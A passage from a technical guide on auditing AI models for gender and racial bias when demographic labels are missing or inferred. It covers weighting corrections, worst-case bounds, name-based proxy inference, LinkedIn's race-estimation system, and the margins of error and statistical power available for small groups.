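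Suppose a model selects 70% of established accounts and 40% of new ones, regardless of gender, and more women than men have new accounts. Gender labels are available for 80% of established accounts but only 20% of new ones.

| | Women | Men | Men − women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established accounts (labelled) | 400 (320) | 700 (560) | |
| New accounts (labelled) | 600 (120) | 300 (60) | |
| True selection rate | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
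| Complete-case estimate | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Weighted estimate | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

The auditor can calculate both labelling rates without knowing the missing genders. Of the 1,100 established accounts, 880 (80%) have a label, as do 180 (20%) of the 900 new ones. Each labelled account is then weighted by the inverse of its group's rate, which is 1.25 for established accounts and 5 for new ones. The 120 labelled new women now count as 600, which restores the true mix of accounts and the true gap.

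This works because new women and new men are equally likely to have a label. If instead 10% of new women and 30% of new men had one, 150 of the 900 new accounts would be labelled and each would get a weight of 6. The 60 labelled women would represent 360 people instead of 600, and the 90 labelled men would represent 540 instead of 300. The weighted gap would be 0.01 instead of the true 0.09. The weights would still add up to 2,000 people, so checking their total would not reveal the mistake.

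The method also requires that every kind of person have some chance of being labelled, because weighting can't represent a country's women if none of them are labelled. Within each kind, labelled and unlabelled people of the same gender must have the same selection rate. Even when all the requirements are met, large weights make an estimate less stable. By a standard approximation, the weighted rate for the 440 labelled women in the table is only about as precise as an unweighted rate from 286 women.

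Researchers can relax the assumption that women and men are equally likely to have a label if they have an outside source that records gender. Hill and Shaw (2013), in *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited*, used such a source to correct a 2008 opt-in survey in which 12.7% of Wikipedia editors were women. Among the US adults who answered that survey as readers of Wikipedia, 39.9% were women, compared with 49.0% in a representative telephone survey by the Pew Research Center. Hill and Shaw combined the two surveys to model how gender, age, education and other characteristics affected a reader's chance of responding to the opt-in survey. They then weighted the editors by the inverse of that chance, which raised women's share from 17.8% to 22.7% among US editors and from 12.7% to 16.1% among all editors.

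They could not test whether the characteristics in both surveys account for all the self-selection, or whether those characteristics affect editors' willingness to respond in the same way as readers'. The figures assume both. If women who edit were especially motivated to answer, the original 12.7% could even have been too high. The global correction is less well supported than the US one because it applies a US model worldwide, although native Russian speakers made up 24.3% of respondents and the Russian edition had 2.5% of Wikipedia's readership. An incomplete response model might also explain why LinkedIn's attempt to weight its race and ethnicity survey, described earlier, got the direction right but the size wrong.

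All such corrections need an assumption about what is the same for labelled and unlabelled people. In *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025) study a related problem, in which the true outcomes are known only for an unrepresentative part of the population. They point out that no correction is possible if that part can differ from the rest in arbitrary ways. One common assumption is that people with the same features are equally likely to be truly positive in both parts. Another is that truly positive people have the same mix of features in both. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues consider these assumptions too restrictive for most real data, and propose a model in which some types of people are over- or under-represented but each type looks the same wherever it occurs. This model is more flexible, but it still relies on an assumption about people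 whose outcomes are unknown.

### Bounding the answer

An auditor who does not want to make such an assumption can calculate the smallest and largest gaps consistent with the records. For a single rate with a known number of missing values, the lowest possible rate counts every missing value as negative, and the highest counts every one as positive. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proves that the width of this range is proportional to the share of missing values, and that no narrower range is valid without further information. If 10% of the values for a yes-or-no rate are missing, the range is ten percentage points wide.

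In a gender audit, the model's decisions about unlabelled people are known, which can narrow the range. For example, an audit might cover 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with gender labels for 90% of each group. The model selects 585 of the 900 labelled men (0.65) and 540 of the 900 labelled women (0.60). The unlabelled pool contains 100 men and 100 women, and the auditor knows which of these 200 people the model selected but not their genders.

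| Selected from the pool of 200 | Most extreme splits | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (half) | 0 men, 100 women | 0.585 | 0.640 | −0.055 |
| 100 (half) | 100 men, 0 women | 0.685 | 0.540 | 0.145 |
| 180 (90%) | 80 men, 100 women | 0.665 | 0.640 | 0.025 |
| 180 (90%) | 100 men, 80 women | 0.685 | 0.620 | 0.065 |

If the model selects half of the pool, the true gap lies between −0.055 and 0.145, and the auditor cannot tell which gender it favours. If it selects 90%, the gap lies between 0.025 and 0.065, so the model favours men, though sampling variance adds its own uncertainty. When the groups are equal in size and in gender coverage, and u is the share of the pool that the model selects, the limits are:

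c × (labelled gap) ± 2 × (1 − c) × (the smaller of u and 1 − u)

In this example, the sign is known whenever the model selects less than 22.5% or more than 77.5% of the pool. The range is narrow when the model selects almost no one or almost everyone, because it then treats most people the same way and it matters little who is a man and who is a woman.

Lower gender coverage widens the range quickly. In the earlier TPR example, 40% of truly positive people had a gender label, the gap among them was −0.10, and the model found 75% of the truly positive people without a label. The resulting range, from −0.34 to 0.26, contains the true gap of 0.02 but also almost any other gap an auditor would have thought plausible.

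The calculation also assumed that the pool is half men and half women. Usually nobody knows the split, because label coverage for each gender depends on how many unlabelled people belong to it. If the auditor knows only that the model selected 180 of the 200, the gap could be positive or negative. If all 180 are women and the other 20 are men, the men's rate is 0.636 and the women's is 0.667, so the gap is −0.031. If all 180 are men and the other 20 are women, the gap is 0.121.

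If a reliable outside survey shows that half of the platform's members are women, the auditor can work out how many women are in the pool and return to the narrower range. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) develops this idea for data held in separate places, such as a company's own records and an external dataset with demographics. It computes the fairness metric for every joint distribution that fits the available datasets, which gives a range for the metric.

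Readers of an audit can calculate bounds only if it reports the right counts. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) added a requirement that the audits state how many people they left out because their category is unknown. In the example above, a reader given only the count of 200 could place the gap only between −0.07 and 0.16. Also reporting how many of the 200 the model selected might narrow the range considerably.

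Shares can be bounded in the same way. In Ekstrand and Kluver's data, 8.8% of the Amazon books are known to be by women and 20.0% by men, which leaves 71.2% unresolved. Women's true share could therefore be anywhere from 8.8%, if men wrote all the unresolved books, to 80%, if women did. The complete-case figure of 30.6%, which counts only books whose author's gender is known, is one point in that range. Women would be the majority if they had written 58% of the unresolved books. For books with explicit ratings on BookCrossing, a reading community with better gender coverage, the range is 24.8% to 63.5%. Women's share of known-gender books is ten points higher there than on Amazon, but the ranges overlap, so the data cannot show which collection has the larger share of books by women.

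Bounds are more useful for Anterior's audit. The published figures imply about 43 errors among the 661 cases with no recorded sex. If all 43 were men's cases and the 618 correct decisions were women's, the error rate would be 2.8 percentage points higher for men. If the reverse were true, it would be 1.8 points higher for women. Both differences are within the five-point limit even after allowing for sampling variance, so the missing labels cannot overturn the conclusion about sex. The same calculation for race gives a range of more than 100 points.

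Sensitivity analysis is a middle course between trusting the labelled records and assuming the worst. It measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) applied it to 14 datasets common in fairness research, using a parameter for how strongly problems such as selection affect the data. Realistic amounts of these problems could make the resulting bounds too wide to be informative. Demographic parity was the most robust criterion, and predictive parity, the type that LinkedIn has adopted, was the most fragile.

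For missing gender labels, the parameter can be δ, the largest difference between the rates of labelled and unlabelled people of the same gender. If gender coverage, c, is equal for men and women, the true gap lies within 2 × (1 − c) × δ of the labelled gap. With 90% coverage and a labelled gap of 5 percentage points in men's favour, the model favours men as long as δ is below 25 points. With 40% coverage, δ would have to be below about four points. In the TPR example, labelled and unlabelled women differed by 20 points.

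## Inferring gender from names and other clues

Most people without a gender label still have a first name on record, which an auditor can use to estimate how likely they are to be women. A model that estimates gender from other data is called a proxy model, and its output, either a gender or a probability, is a proxy label. Proxy labels can greatly increase gender coverage, but they contain errors. If those errors are related to how the audited model treats people, they can make a fairness gap look larger or smaller than it is, or hide it.

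### From a name to a probability

The simplest proxy model is a table of names. If a country's birth records list 900 girls and 100 boys with a certain name, the table gives anyone with that name a 90% probability of being a woman. Commercial services use larger collections of names, and some also use the surname or the country, because a name like Andrea is usually a man's in Italy and a woman's in Germany.

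The share of women on the platform matters too. By Bayes' rule,

P(woman | name) = P(name | woman) × P(woman) ÷ P(name)

where P(woman) is the share of women among the people in the audit. In a population that is half women, a name with a 90% probability is nine times as common among women as among men. On a platform with four men for every woman, the odds for the same name fall from 9:1 to 9:4, and the probability falls from 90% to 69%. An auditor who copied the 90% from the birth records would count too many women.

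### Thresholding and weighting

An auditor can use these probabilities in two ways. Thresholding assigns a gender to everyone whose probability for that gender exceeds a threshold of at least 0.5, and drops the rest. Weighting counts every person in both groups, so someone with a 60% probability of being a woman counts as 0.6 of a woman and 0.4 of a man. If pᵢ is person i's probability of belonging to a group and Yᵢ is 1 when the model selects that person, the two estimates of the group's selection rate are:

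- Thresholded rate = the average of Yᵢ over people whose pᵢ exceeds the threshold
- Weighted rate = Σ pᵢYᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) derived the statistical bias of both estimates. They used data on race. US law bars credit card and car loan companies from requiring applicants to state their race, so regulators have inferred it from surnames and addresses. One such analysis supported a $98 million fine against a car lender, but other researchers found that the method seemed to exaggerate disparities. The paper's algebra explains why, and it applies equally to gender.

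Two invented lenders illustrate the problem. Each has 100 applicants from group a and 100 from group b, and the only clue to an applicant's group is the neighbourhood. Group a makes up 70% of the high-income neighbourhood and 30% of the low-income one. One lender looks only at income. The other favours group b by ten percentage points within each neighbourhood but still approves more people with high incomes.

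| Loans approved | High-income area | Low-income area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income-only lender, group a | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% |
| Income-only lender, group b | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 30% |
| Lender favouring b, group a | 49 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 55% |
| Lender favouring b, group b | 24 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 45% |

Thresholding at 0.5 labels everyone in the high-income area as group a and everyone in the low-income area as group b. Weighting counts each high-income applicant as 0.7 of group a and 0.3 of group b, and does the reverse for low-income applicants. The gaps, a minus b in percentage points, are:

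| | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income-only lender | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Lender favouring b | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |

The income-only lender approves 70% of group a and 30% of group b, a gap of 40 points. Thresholding gives a gap of 100 points, because it counts group b's approved applicants as members of group a and group a's rejected applicants as members of group b. Weighting gives the correct gap. For the lender favouring b, weighting estimates 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2 approvals per 100 applicants for group a and 40.8 for group b. The estimated gap is therefore 18.4 points, which is 8.4 points too large.

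Chen and colleagues' formula for the weighted estimate explains the difference. In a large dataset, and if the probabilities themselves are correct, the error in a group's rate is:

weighted rate − true rate = −(average within-proxy covariance of membership and outcome) ÷ (the group's share of the population)

"Within-proxy" means among people with the same proxy data, here the same neighbourhood. If a share p of those people belongs to the group, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the group's rate and everyone else's. The income-only lender treats neighbours identically, so the covariance is zero and weighting introduces no error. The other lender approves members of group a ten percentage points less often than their neighbours, so the covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.021 in both areas. Reversing the sign and dividing by group a's share of 0.5 gives an error of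 +4.2 points, so the group's estimated rate is 59.2% instead of 55%. Group b's error is −4.2 points.

Thresholding is also sensitive to differences between neighbourhoods. Chen and colleagues tested thresholding and weighting on about 17 million US mortgage applications with self-reported race, using the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants were approved less often in tracts where their own group was concentrated. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. Weighting understated the gaps.

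### The same algebra with first names

Names are less closely tied to income than neighbourhoods are, so a model that ranks job candidates may treat women called Maria much like women called Anna. If it treats women and men differently, much of the gap may lie between women and men who share a name, and weighting misses that part.

Suppose 1,000 people have names held by women 90% of the time, and another 1,000 have names held by men 90% of the time. The model selects 60% of men and 50% of women, whatever their names. It therefore selects 59% of the people with mostly male names and 51% of those with mostly female names. Thresholding gives a gap of 8 points. Weighting gives 0.9 × 59 + 0.1 × 51 = 58.2% for men and 51.8% for women, a gap of 6.4 points. Both methods understate the true gap of 10 points, weighting by more, even though guessing gender from these names is right for 90% of people.

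If the proxy uses every input that determines the model's decision, people with the same inputs get the same decision, so the covariance is zero and weighting would give the right selection rates. However, the auditor would have to predict gender from whole profiles instead of names, and weighting could still give the wrong TPR, which also depends on the true outcome.

In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) derived the error that inferred gender probabilities introduce into metrics that involve true outcomes. For the TPR, this error depends on how wrong the probabilities are, on average, among the truly positive people the model found and among those it missed. Suppose the model finds 60 of 100 truly positive women and 80 of 100 truly positive men, a gap of 20 points. Adding up the probabilities inferred from names gives 63 women among the 140 people found and 37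 among the 60 missed. The total of 100 women is correct, so the proxy looks perfectly calibrated. Yet the weighted TPRs are 63% for women and 77% for men, which reduces the measured gap to 14 points.

When Wastvedt and colleagues increased their simulated sample from 1,000 to 10,000 cases, the sampling variance fell but the statistical bias did not change. Sampling error was still the larger problem in most of their scenarios, and they expect the same for small groups in practice. They suggest that auditors choose a plausible range for each of the two average errors and report the resulting range of rates. This requires fewer assumptions than a single corrected figure and gives a narrower range than worst-case bounds.

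### Names that a service cannot place

Services that infer gender from names do not return a gender for every name. *Hidden or Inferred* (Olulana, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) tested three services on basketball players, criminal defendants and Boston Marathon runners whose sex was on record. The ranges below cover the three datasets.

| Service | No result | Wrong, among results given |
|---|---|---|
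| Gender API | 1–4% | 3–6% |
| Behind the Name | 16–25% | 1–4% |
| Namsor | 59–60% | 0–3% |

The services that answered less often were also wrong less often, so an accuracy figure means little without the share of names it covers. A service can also fail to answer more often for one gender than the other. The published counts imply that Behind the Name gave no result for about 37% of female and 20% of male basketball players, 33% and 23% of defendants, and 19% and 14% of marathon runners. An auditor who used it on the basketball data would find that women made up 18% of the labelled players, when their true share was 22%. Namsor gave no result for far more of these players, but at about the same rate for women and men, so the women's share stayed at 22%.

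How an auditor handles names that the service cannot classify can matter more than the service's accuracy. Olulana and colleagues assigned every such name to the disadvantaged group, so that none of its members would lose a benefit by being misclassified. With Namsor, this rule labelled 464 male basketball players as women. About two thirds of the players labelled as women were men, although Namsor itself had made no mistakes on that dataset.

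The same problem arises when a service fails more often on names from some countries than others. A service built on one region's names may recognise few from another, and writing Chinese names in the Latin alphabet removes characters that can indicate gender. Suppose a platform has 5,000 women and 5,000 men in each of two countries, and a service labels 95% of the names in one country and 40% in the other, all correctly.

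| | Names labelled | Men selected | Women selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered country | 95% | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Poorly covered country | 40% | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Both, everyone | – | 55.0% | 42.5% | 12.5 points |
| Both, labelled people only | 67.5% | 57.0% | 47.6% | 9.4 points |

The labels have no errors, but the combined gap is three points too small because the country with the larger gap has fewer labels. Reporting gender coverage by country before and after inference would reveal this imbalance.

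Researchers sometimes exclude difficult names before inferring gender. In *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) removed GoodReads authors whose names contained non-English letters, then trained a model to predict the remaining authors' gender from their first names. The model mislabelled about 9% of men and 12% of women, but those rates may not hold for the removed authors.

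### Proxy labels in rankings

Two wrong gender labels can hide complete segregation in a ranking. Ghazimatin and colleagues give the example of a recruiting tool that ranks two men, Bob and Charles, above two women, Alicia and Clair. If a proxy model mistakes Charles for a woman and Clair for a man, the order becomes man, woman, woman, man. A pairwise metric compares how often men rank above women with how often women rank above men. The men are ahead in all four pairs under the true labels, but the proxy labels put men ahead in two pairs and women ahead in the other two, so the ranking looks fair.

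A metric based on exposure would still show a disparity with the proxy labels, though it would understate it. A common version gives the person at rank r an exposure of 1 ÷ log₂(r + 1), because people pay more attention to the top of a list. The women's average exposure is 57% of the men's with the true labels and 79% with the proxy labels.

Ghazimatin and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the true fairness metric from proxy labels without an assumption about the labels' errors. For example, a ranking may have nothing to do with gender, while the proxy model happens to label everyone in the top half a man and everyone in the bottom half a woman. Another ranking may put every man above every woman, while the proxy model labels everyone correctly. An auditor sees the same labels in the same order in both cases, although the first ranking is perfectly fair and the second is as unfair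 as possible.

They offer corrections under two alternative assumptions. One is that, among people of the same gender, the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the ranking score. The other is that people with the same proxy label have the same distribution of scores, whatever their true gender. Let e be the share of men labelled as women plus the share of women labelled as men. When the groups are the same size and have equal error rates, the corrections to the pairwise gap are:

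- Mistakes unrelated to score: true gap = proxy gap ÷ (1 − e)
- Score unrelated to gender, given the proxy label: true gap = proxy gap × (1 − e)

The same algebra applies to selection rates. In the example with 90% male and female names, e is 0.2 and thresholding gave a gap of 8 points. The first formula turns this into 10 points and the second into 6.4. Only the first is correct in this example, because the model treated people of the same gender alike whatever their names. Without true labels, an auditor could not tell from the data which formula to use.

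Ghazimatin and colleagues ranked the GoodReads authors by number of fans and assumed that the proxy's mistakes were unrelated to the score. The corrected metrics were much closer to the truth than the uncorrected ones. The method needs the proxy's error rates, which an auditor can estimate by labeling a random sample. It becomes unstable when e is close to 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

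Companies also use inferred gender to change rankings. Olulana and colleagues flipped a growing share of the gender labels in four datasets, then measured the results using the true labels. Up to an error rate of about 15–20%, methods designed to make a ranking fairer brought the two groups' exposure closer together than a model that ignored gender. At higher error rates, much of that benefit disappeared. Methods that reorder a finished ranking were less affected by errors than methods that build fairness into the model's training. An audit of a reordered list should not reuse the inferred labels, because the reordering balances those labels directly and the list will tend to look fair however wrong they are.

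### Names shown to a chatbot

Eloundou and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, described earlier, uses names as an experimental input instead of inferring the user's gender from them, so the covariance error does not arise. It measures the effect of a typically female name compared with a typically male one. Names can also suggest age, ethnicity or class, so comparing one Emily with one Jamal would mix several effects. Using many names, matched on these other characteristics, reduces the problem.

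This experiment misses some differences, such as those tied to how women and men write. To measure them, an auditor would have to compare real conversations and could weight each one by the gender probability of the user's name. The covariance formula applies again, so if women get worse answers than men with the same name, the weighted comparison will understate the gap.

### LinkedIn's system for race and ethnicity

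LinkedIn uses weighting in production, for race and ethnicity in the United States. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, set out the design, and Osoba and colleagues reported in 2026 on the deployed version. The system estimates each member's probability of belonging to six categories from the member's surname and postal area:

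P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Both terms come from the 2010 US census. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each racial group, which is not strictly true. For example, Badrinarayanan and colleagues note that Asian Americans with the surname Kim are more common in places such as Koreatown in Los Angeles. The system also uses the small voluntary survey described earlier. It never assigns a member to a single category, it deletes the individual probabilities after each measurement, and members can opt out.

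Weighting suits the encrypted computation described earlier. The team with the demographic data multiplies the other team's encrypted results by known probabilities and adds them up, which the encryption scheme allows without decryption. The team cannot divide encrypted numbers, so it computes the numerator and denominator of each weighted average separately and leaves the division until after decryption. In the 2024 tests, the system matched tables of 20 million rows each in under an hour.

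Even with encryption, someone could learn about an individual by comparing the totals from repeated measurements. LinkedIn therefore changes some survey answers at random before using them. Each answer has a 94.74% chance of staying the same and a 5.26% chance of changing to one of the other five categories, so nobody who sees a record can be sure that it shows the member's real answer.

This noise affects small groups most. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people who answer the survey belong to one group. About 95 of them keep the group's label, but about 104 of the other 9,900 people get it by chance. More than half the people with the label are then not in the group, so the measured gap between this group and everyone else would shrink by roughly half.

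An analyst who knows the probabilities can correct the count by subtracting the expected number of false labels and rescaling. This removes the statistical bias but leaves extra variance. Over repeated surveys, the group's count would typically vary by about 10 people without the privacy noise and about 15 with it. The variance more than doubles, which is equivalent to losing over half the respondents. The effect on the final result is smaller in LinkedIn's system because most members' probabilities come from the census tables. Badrinarayanan and colleagues listed correcting for the noise as future work.

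The system also lowers any probability above 0.825 and spreads the difference over the other categories, so that survey answers do not stand out from census estimates. A survey answer starts with a probability of 1, so even an unchanged answer counts partly towards groups the member did not choose, which makes the groups look more alike.

Osoba and colleagues found no statistically significant disparities in the two ranking systems they measured, but this is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it would be with known labels. They warn that members whose names and locations are uninformative count almost equally towards every group, which pulls measured gaps towards zero. Their confidence intervals account for sampling variance but not for errors in the race probabilities.

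A simpler measurement shows why LinkedIn did not rely on its survey alone. The system estimated that 23.3% of White members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles, while a separate analysis of survey respondents gave 34.6% and 33.4%. The gaps between the two racial groups are similar, at 1.4 and 1.2 percentage points, but respondents were much more likely to hold senior roles than the system estimated for members in general.

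### Whether to infer gender at all

Ekstrand and Kluver chose not to infer the gender of book authors. They argue that inference from names or faces reduces gender to outward signs and often relies on stereotypes, which it then reinforces. They add that face-based systems recognise gender more accurately in people with lighter skin. In their view, such techniques are not "a sound basis for understanding the social effects of computing systems." They also cite guidance that library cataloguers should not assume an author's gender from a name or picture, and should rely on explicit statements or on the pronouns in official sources such as the author's biography.

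Inferring gender from every available name would have raised gender coverage of the Amazon books from 28.8% to at most 46.7%, because more than half of them had no listed author.

Osoba and colleagues argue that without any estimate of race or ethnicity, important disparities in AI systems would go undetected and unaddressed. They also acknowledge serious risks. Someone might identify individuals from the totals or reuse the data to discriminate, and such harms would fall hardest on the people the measurement is meant to protect. To limit these risks, they estimate probabilities only for the duration of a measurement and report only totals.

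That answer meets part of the objection when the attribute is gender. With weighting, an auditor does not label any individual a woman, and deleting the probabilities prevents anyone from using them to target her. But a table with one column for women and one for men divides every non-binary person between the two, and it may count a transgender woman mostly as a man if her account still shows an old name. Better name data would not fix either problem. A gap between inferred women and inferred men does not measure how the model treats these groups, so an auditor needs people to state their own gender.

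## How uncertain a gap is when a group is small

Even if every gender label is present and correct, a measured gap has sampling variance. The auditor can calculate this variance from each group's rate and effective count.

### The smaller group sets the margin of error

Suppose a model finds each truly positive woman with probability p. Each woman then counts as a 1 or a 0, with variance p(1 − p), and the average over n independent women has variance p(1 − p)/n. The same holds for men. If the two groups are independent, the variance of the gap is the sum:

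Var(D) = p(w)(1 − p(w)) ÷ n(w) + p(m)(1 − p(m)) ÷ n(m)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the random error. The measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval.

The country described earlier, with 200,000 records and 2% gender coverage, had gender labels for 12 truly positive women and 28 truly positive men. If the true TPRs are 0.75 for women and 0.80 for men, the women contribute 0.1875 ÷ 12 = 0.0156 to the variance of the gap and the men contribute 0.16 ÷ 28 = 0.0057, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.146. The gap of 5 percentage points therefore has a margin of error of about plus or minus 29 points.

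Almost three quarters of that variance comes from the women. Adding men hardly helps:

| Truly positive women | Truly positive men | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28 | 0.146 | 28.6 points |
| 12 | Unlimited | 0.125 | 24.5 points |
| 28 | 28 | 0.111 | 21.8 points |

Adding sixteen women would improve the estimate more than adding any number of men. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that the variance of a gap shrinks in proportion to the size of the smaller group.

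These margins assume that measured gaps follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation here because the TPR for 12 women can take only 13 values. The 29-point margin is a rough guide to the uncertainty, and an auditor should not use it to decide a close case.

*Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) shows how coarse such rates are. It simulated a classifier that made mistakes on 10% of people in every group, so the true gap was zero. When one group had 10 members and the other 990, the middle 90% of the FPR gaps ran from −0.115 to 0.188. Only seven people in the smaller group were truly negative, so the ends of this range correspond roughly to zero and two false positives in that group.

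Their example with real data started with 3,630 students and a model that predicted who would graduate. Among students who dropped out, the model wrongly predicted that 67.9% of the women and 61.6% of the men would graduate. The gap is 6.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 15.3. The interval is wide because the test set, 30% of the data, held only about 210 dropouts of each gender.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits can be reproduced, compared the TPRs of two racial groups on 43 and 31 hospital readmissions, which came from 38 and 24 patients. If the model tends to make similar predictions for the same patient's visits, it is safer to count patients than readmissions. With TPRs near 50%, the margin would be about 26 points instead of 23.

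### The smallest gap a test would usually find

A significance test at the 5% level reports a gap when the measured value is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The power of the test is its chance of doing so when a true gap of a given size exists. For 80% power, the true gap has to be about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), which gives the minimum detectable gap:

minimum detectable gap ≈ 2.80 × standard error

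With 12 women and 28 men it is about 41 points. Turning the formula around gives the count needed in each of two equal groups:

n per group ≈ 2.80² × [p(w)(1 − p(w)) + p(m)(1 − p(m))] ÷ gap²

For TPRs of 0.75 and 0.80, this comes to about 1,090 truly positive people of each gender. If 1% of women are truly positive, the auditor needs 109,000 labelled women. If women make up 30% of labelled people and gender coverage is 2%, she needs about 18 million records. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps, with the men's TPR fixed at 0.80.

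| Gap to detect | Truly positive people per gender | Labelled women | Records at 2% gender coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 80 | 8,000 | 1.3 million |
| 10 points | 290 | 29,000 | 4.8 million |
| 5 points | 1,090 | 109,000 | 18 million |
| 2 points | 6,500 | 650,000 | 108 million |

These figures are slightly too high, because 18 million records would also include about 2,550 truly positive men. Allowing for the extra men, about 800 women and 13 million records would be enough to detect a 5-point gap, which is still 67 times as many records as the country has. Even if everyone stated a gender, the country would have 600 truly positive women and 1,400 truly positive men, and the minimum detectable gap would be 5.8 points.

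An auditor who runs the test on 12 women and 28 men has about a 6% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm if there were no gap. To reach significance, the measured gap must be at least about 29 points, nearly six times the true size. About one in six significant results would show the gap in the wrong direction.

Published audits often have too few people in each group. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, estimates that detecting a 5-point gap requires about 8,000 patients per group. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark is that large. The median subgroup has 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, has 30. The requirement is probably somewhat higher than 8,000, since the paper's simulation gives a power of 73% at that size and 88% at 12,000. The same table lists a minimum detectable gap of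 1.6 points for 8,000 patients. The two figures cannot refer to the same test, because a test that usually detects a 1.6-point gap would almost never miss a 5-point one. One column may count all patients and the other only those who are truly positive.

### Four intervals for the same counts

Suppose that in one sample from the country, the model finds all 12 women and 22 of the 28 men. The gap, men minus women, is −0.21, so the model seems to favour women. The 95% interval depends on the method:

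| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | −0.37 | −0.06 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | −0.35 | 0.05 |
| Bernstein, variance taken from the sample | −0.56 | 0.13 |
| Newcombe | −0.40 | 0.05 |

Only the Wald interval, the one used so far, excludes zero. It is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the measured rates put into the variance formula. The women's measured TPR is 1, so their variance comes out as 1 × 0 ÷ 12 = 0. The formula therefore treats the TPR of 12 women as if it were known exactly, and the whole margin of error comes from the men's variance.

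This failure is common when rates are high. If the model's true TPR for women is 95%, it will find all 12 women in 54% of samples. In each of those samples, the Wald interval for the women's TPR runs from 1 to 1 and excludes the true value. Its coverage, the share of samples in which the interval contains the true value, is therefore below 46% instead of the intended 95%.

Choi and colleagues use Newcombe's method for gaps between two proportions. It computes an interval for each group, which stays wide even when the rate is 0 or 1, and then combines the two intervals. If the rate is 1 in a group of 12 women, the interval for that group runs from 0.76 to 1. Newcombe's method needs no more data than the Wald interval and is nearly as easy to compute, so there is little reason to prefer Wald for small groups.

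The Bayesian interval starts from four counts: women found, women missed, men found and men missed. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues model these counts with a multinomial distribution, in which each person has some probability of falling into each of the four categories. They describe these unknown probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution. Their default "flat" prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary person to each category. A computer then draws thousands of plausible sets of probabilities, calculates the gap for each, and keeps the middle 95% of the gaps as the credible interval. Given the prior and the data, the true gap has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval.

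For the counts above, the imaginary missed woman keeps the method from treating the women's TPR as certain. The method gives a 5.8% probability that the model actually finds men more often than women, so the interval includes zero.

But with very few people, the prior can matter as much as the data. In Ferrara and colleagues' example from Adult, a census dataset used to predict high incomes, one group had two members. The Wald interval for the group's selection rate gap ran from −0.204 to −0.192, which is far too narrow for two people. The Bayesian interval with a flat prior ran from −0.190 to 0.488. When they based the prior on the training data instead, the upper limit fell to between 0.000 and 0.037, depending on how much weight the prior had.

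A flat prior can even create a gap. Suppose a model finds 12 of 12 women and 2,800 of 2,800 men. The imaginary missed person that the prior adds to each group pulls the women's estimated TPR down to 0.93 but leaves the men's at almost exactly 1. The probability that women's TPR is at least as high as men's is then only 0.5%. The 95% interval for the gap excludes zero, so the audit would report that the model disadvantages women even though it found all of them. An auditor should try more than one prior when one group is tiny and the other is huge.

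The Bernstein bound makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and holds for any sample size. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, applied it to fairness gaps in language processing, where few datasets record gender and researchers often label a small sample by hand. For n labelled cases,

P(|D − d| > t) ≤ 2 exp[−n t² ÷ (2σ² + 2Ct ÷ 3γ)]

Here C is the largest penalty for a mistake (1 if every error counts the same), γ is the smaller group's minimum share of the population, and σ² is the variance of one case's contribution to the gap. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the 95% margin.

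This generality makes the intervals wider. Ethayarajh tested the bound on a language dataset with examples from ten genres, such as fiction and travel, and compared how often annotators disagreed about each genre. With as few as 100 examples, the 95% interval contained the true gap every time. A well-calibrated 95% interval should miss about one time in twenty, which suggests that these intervals were wider than necessary.

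Calculating the bound also requires the true variance, which the auditor does not know. In the example of 12 women and 28 men, the sample variance gives a margin of 34 points, but using it assumes that errors for women are impossible, as the Wald interval does. The largest variance the formula allows gives a margin of 154 points, although no gap can exceed 100.

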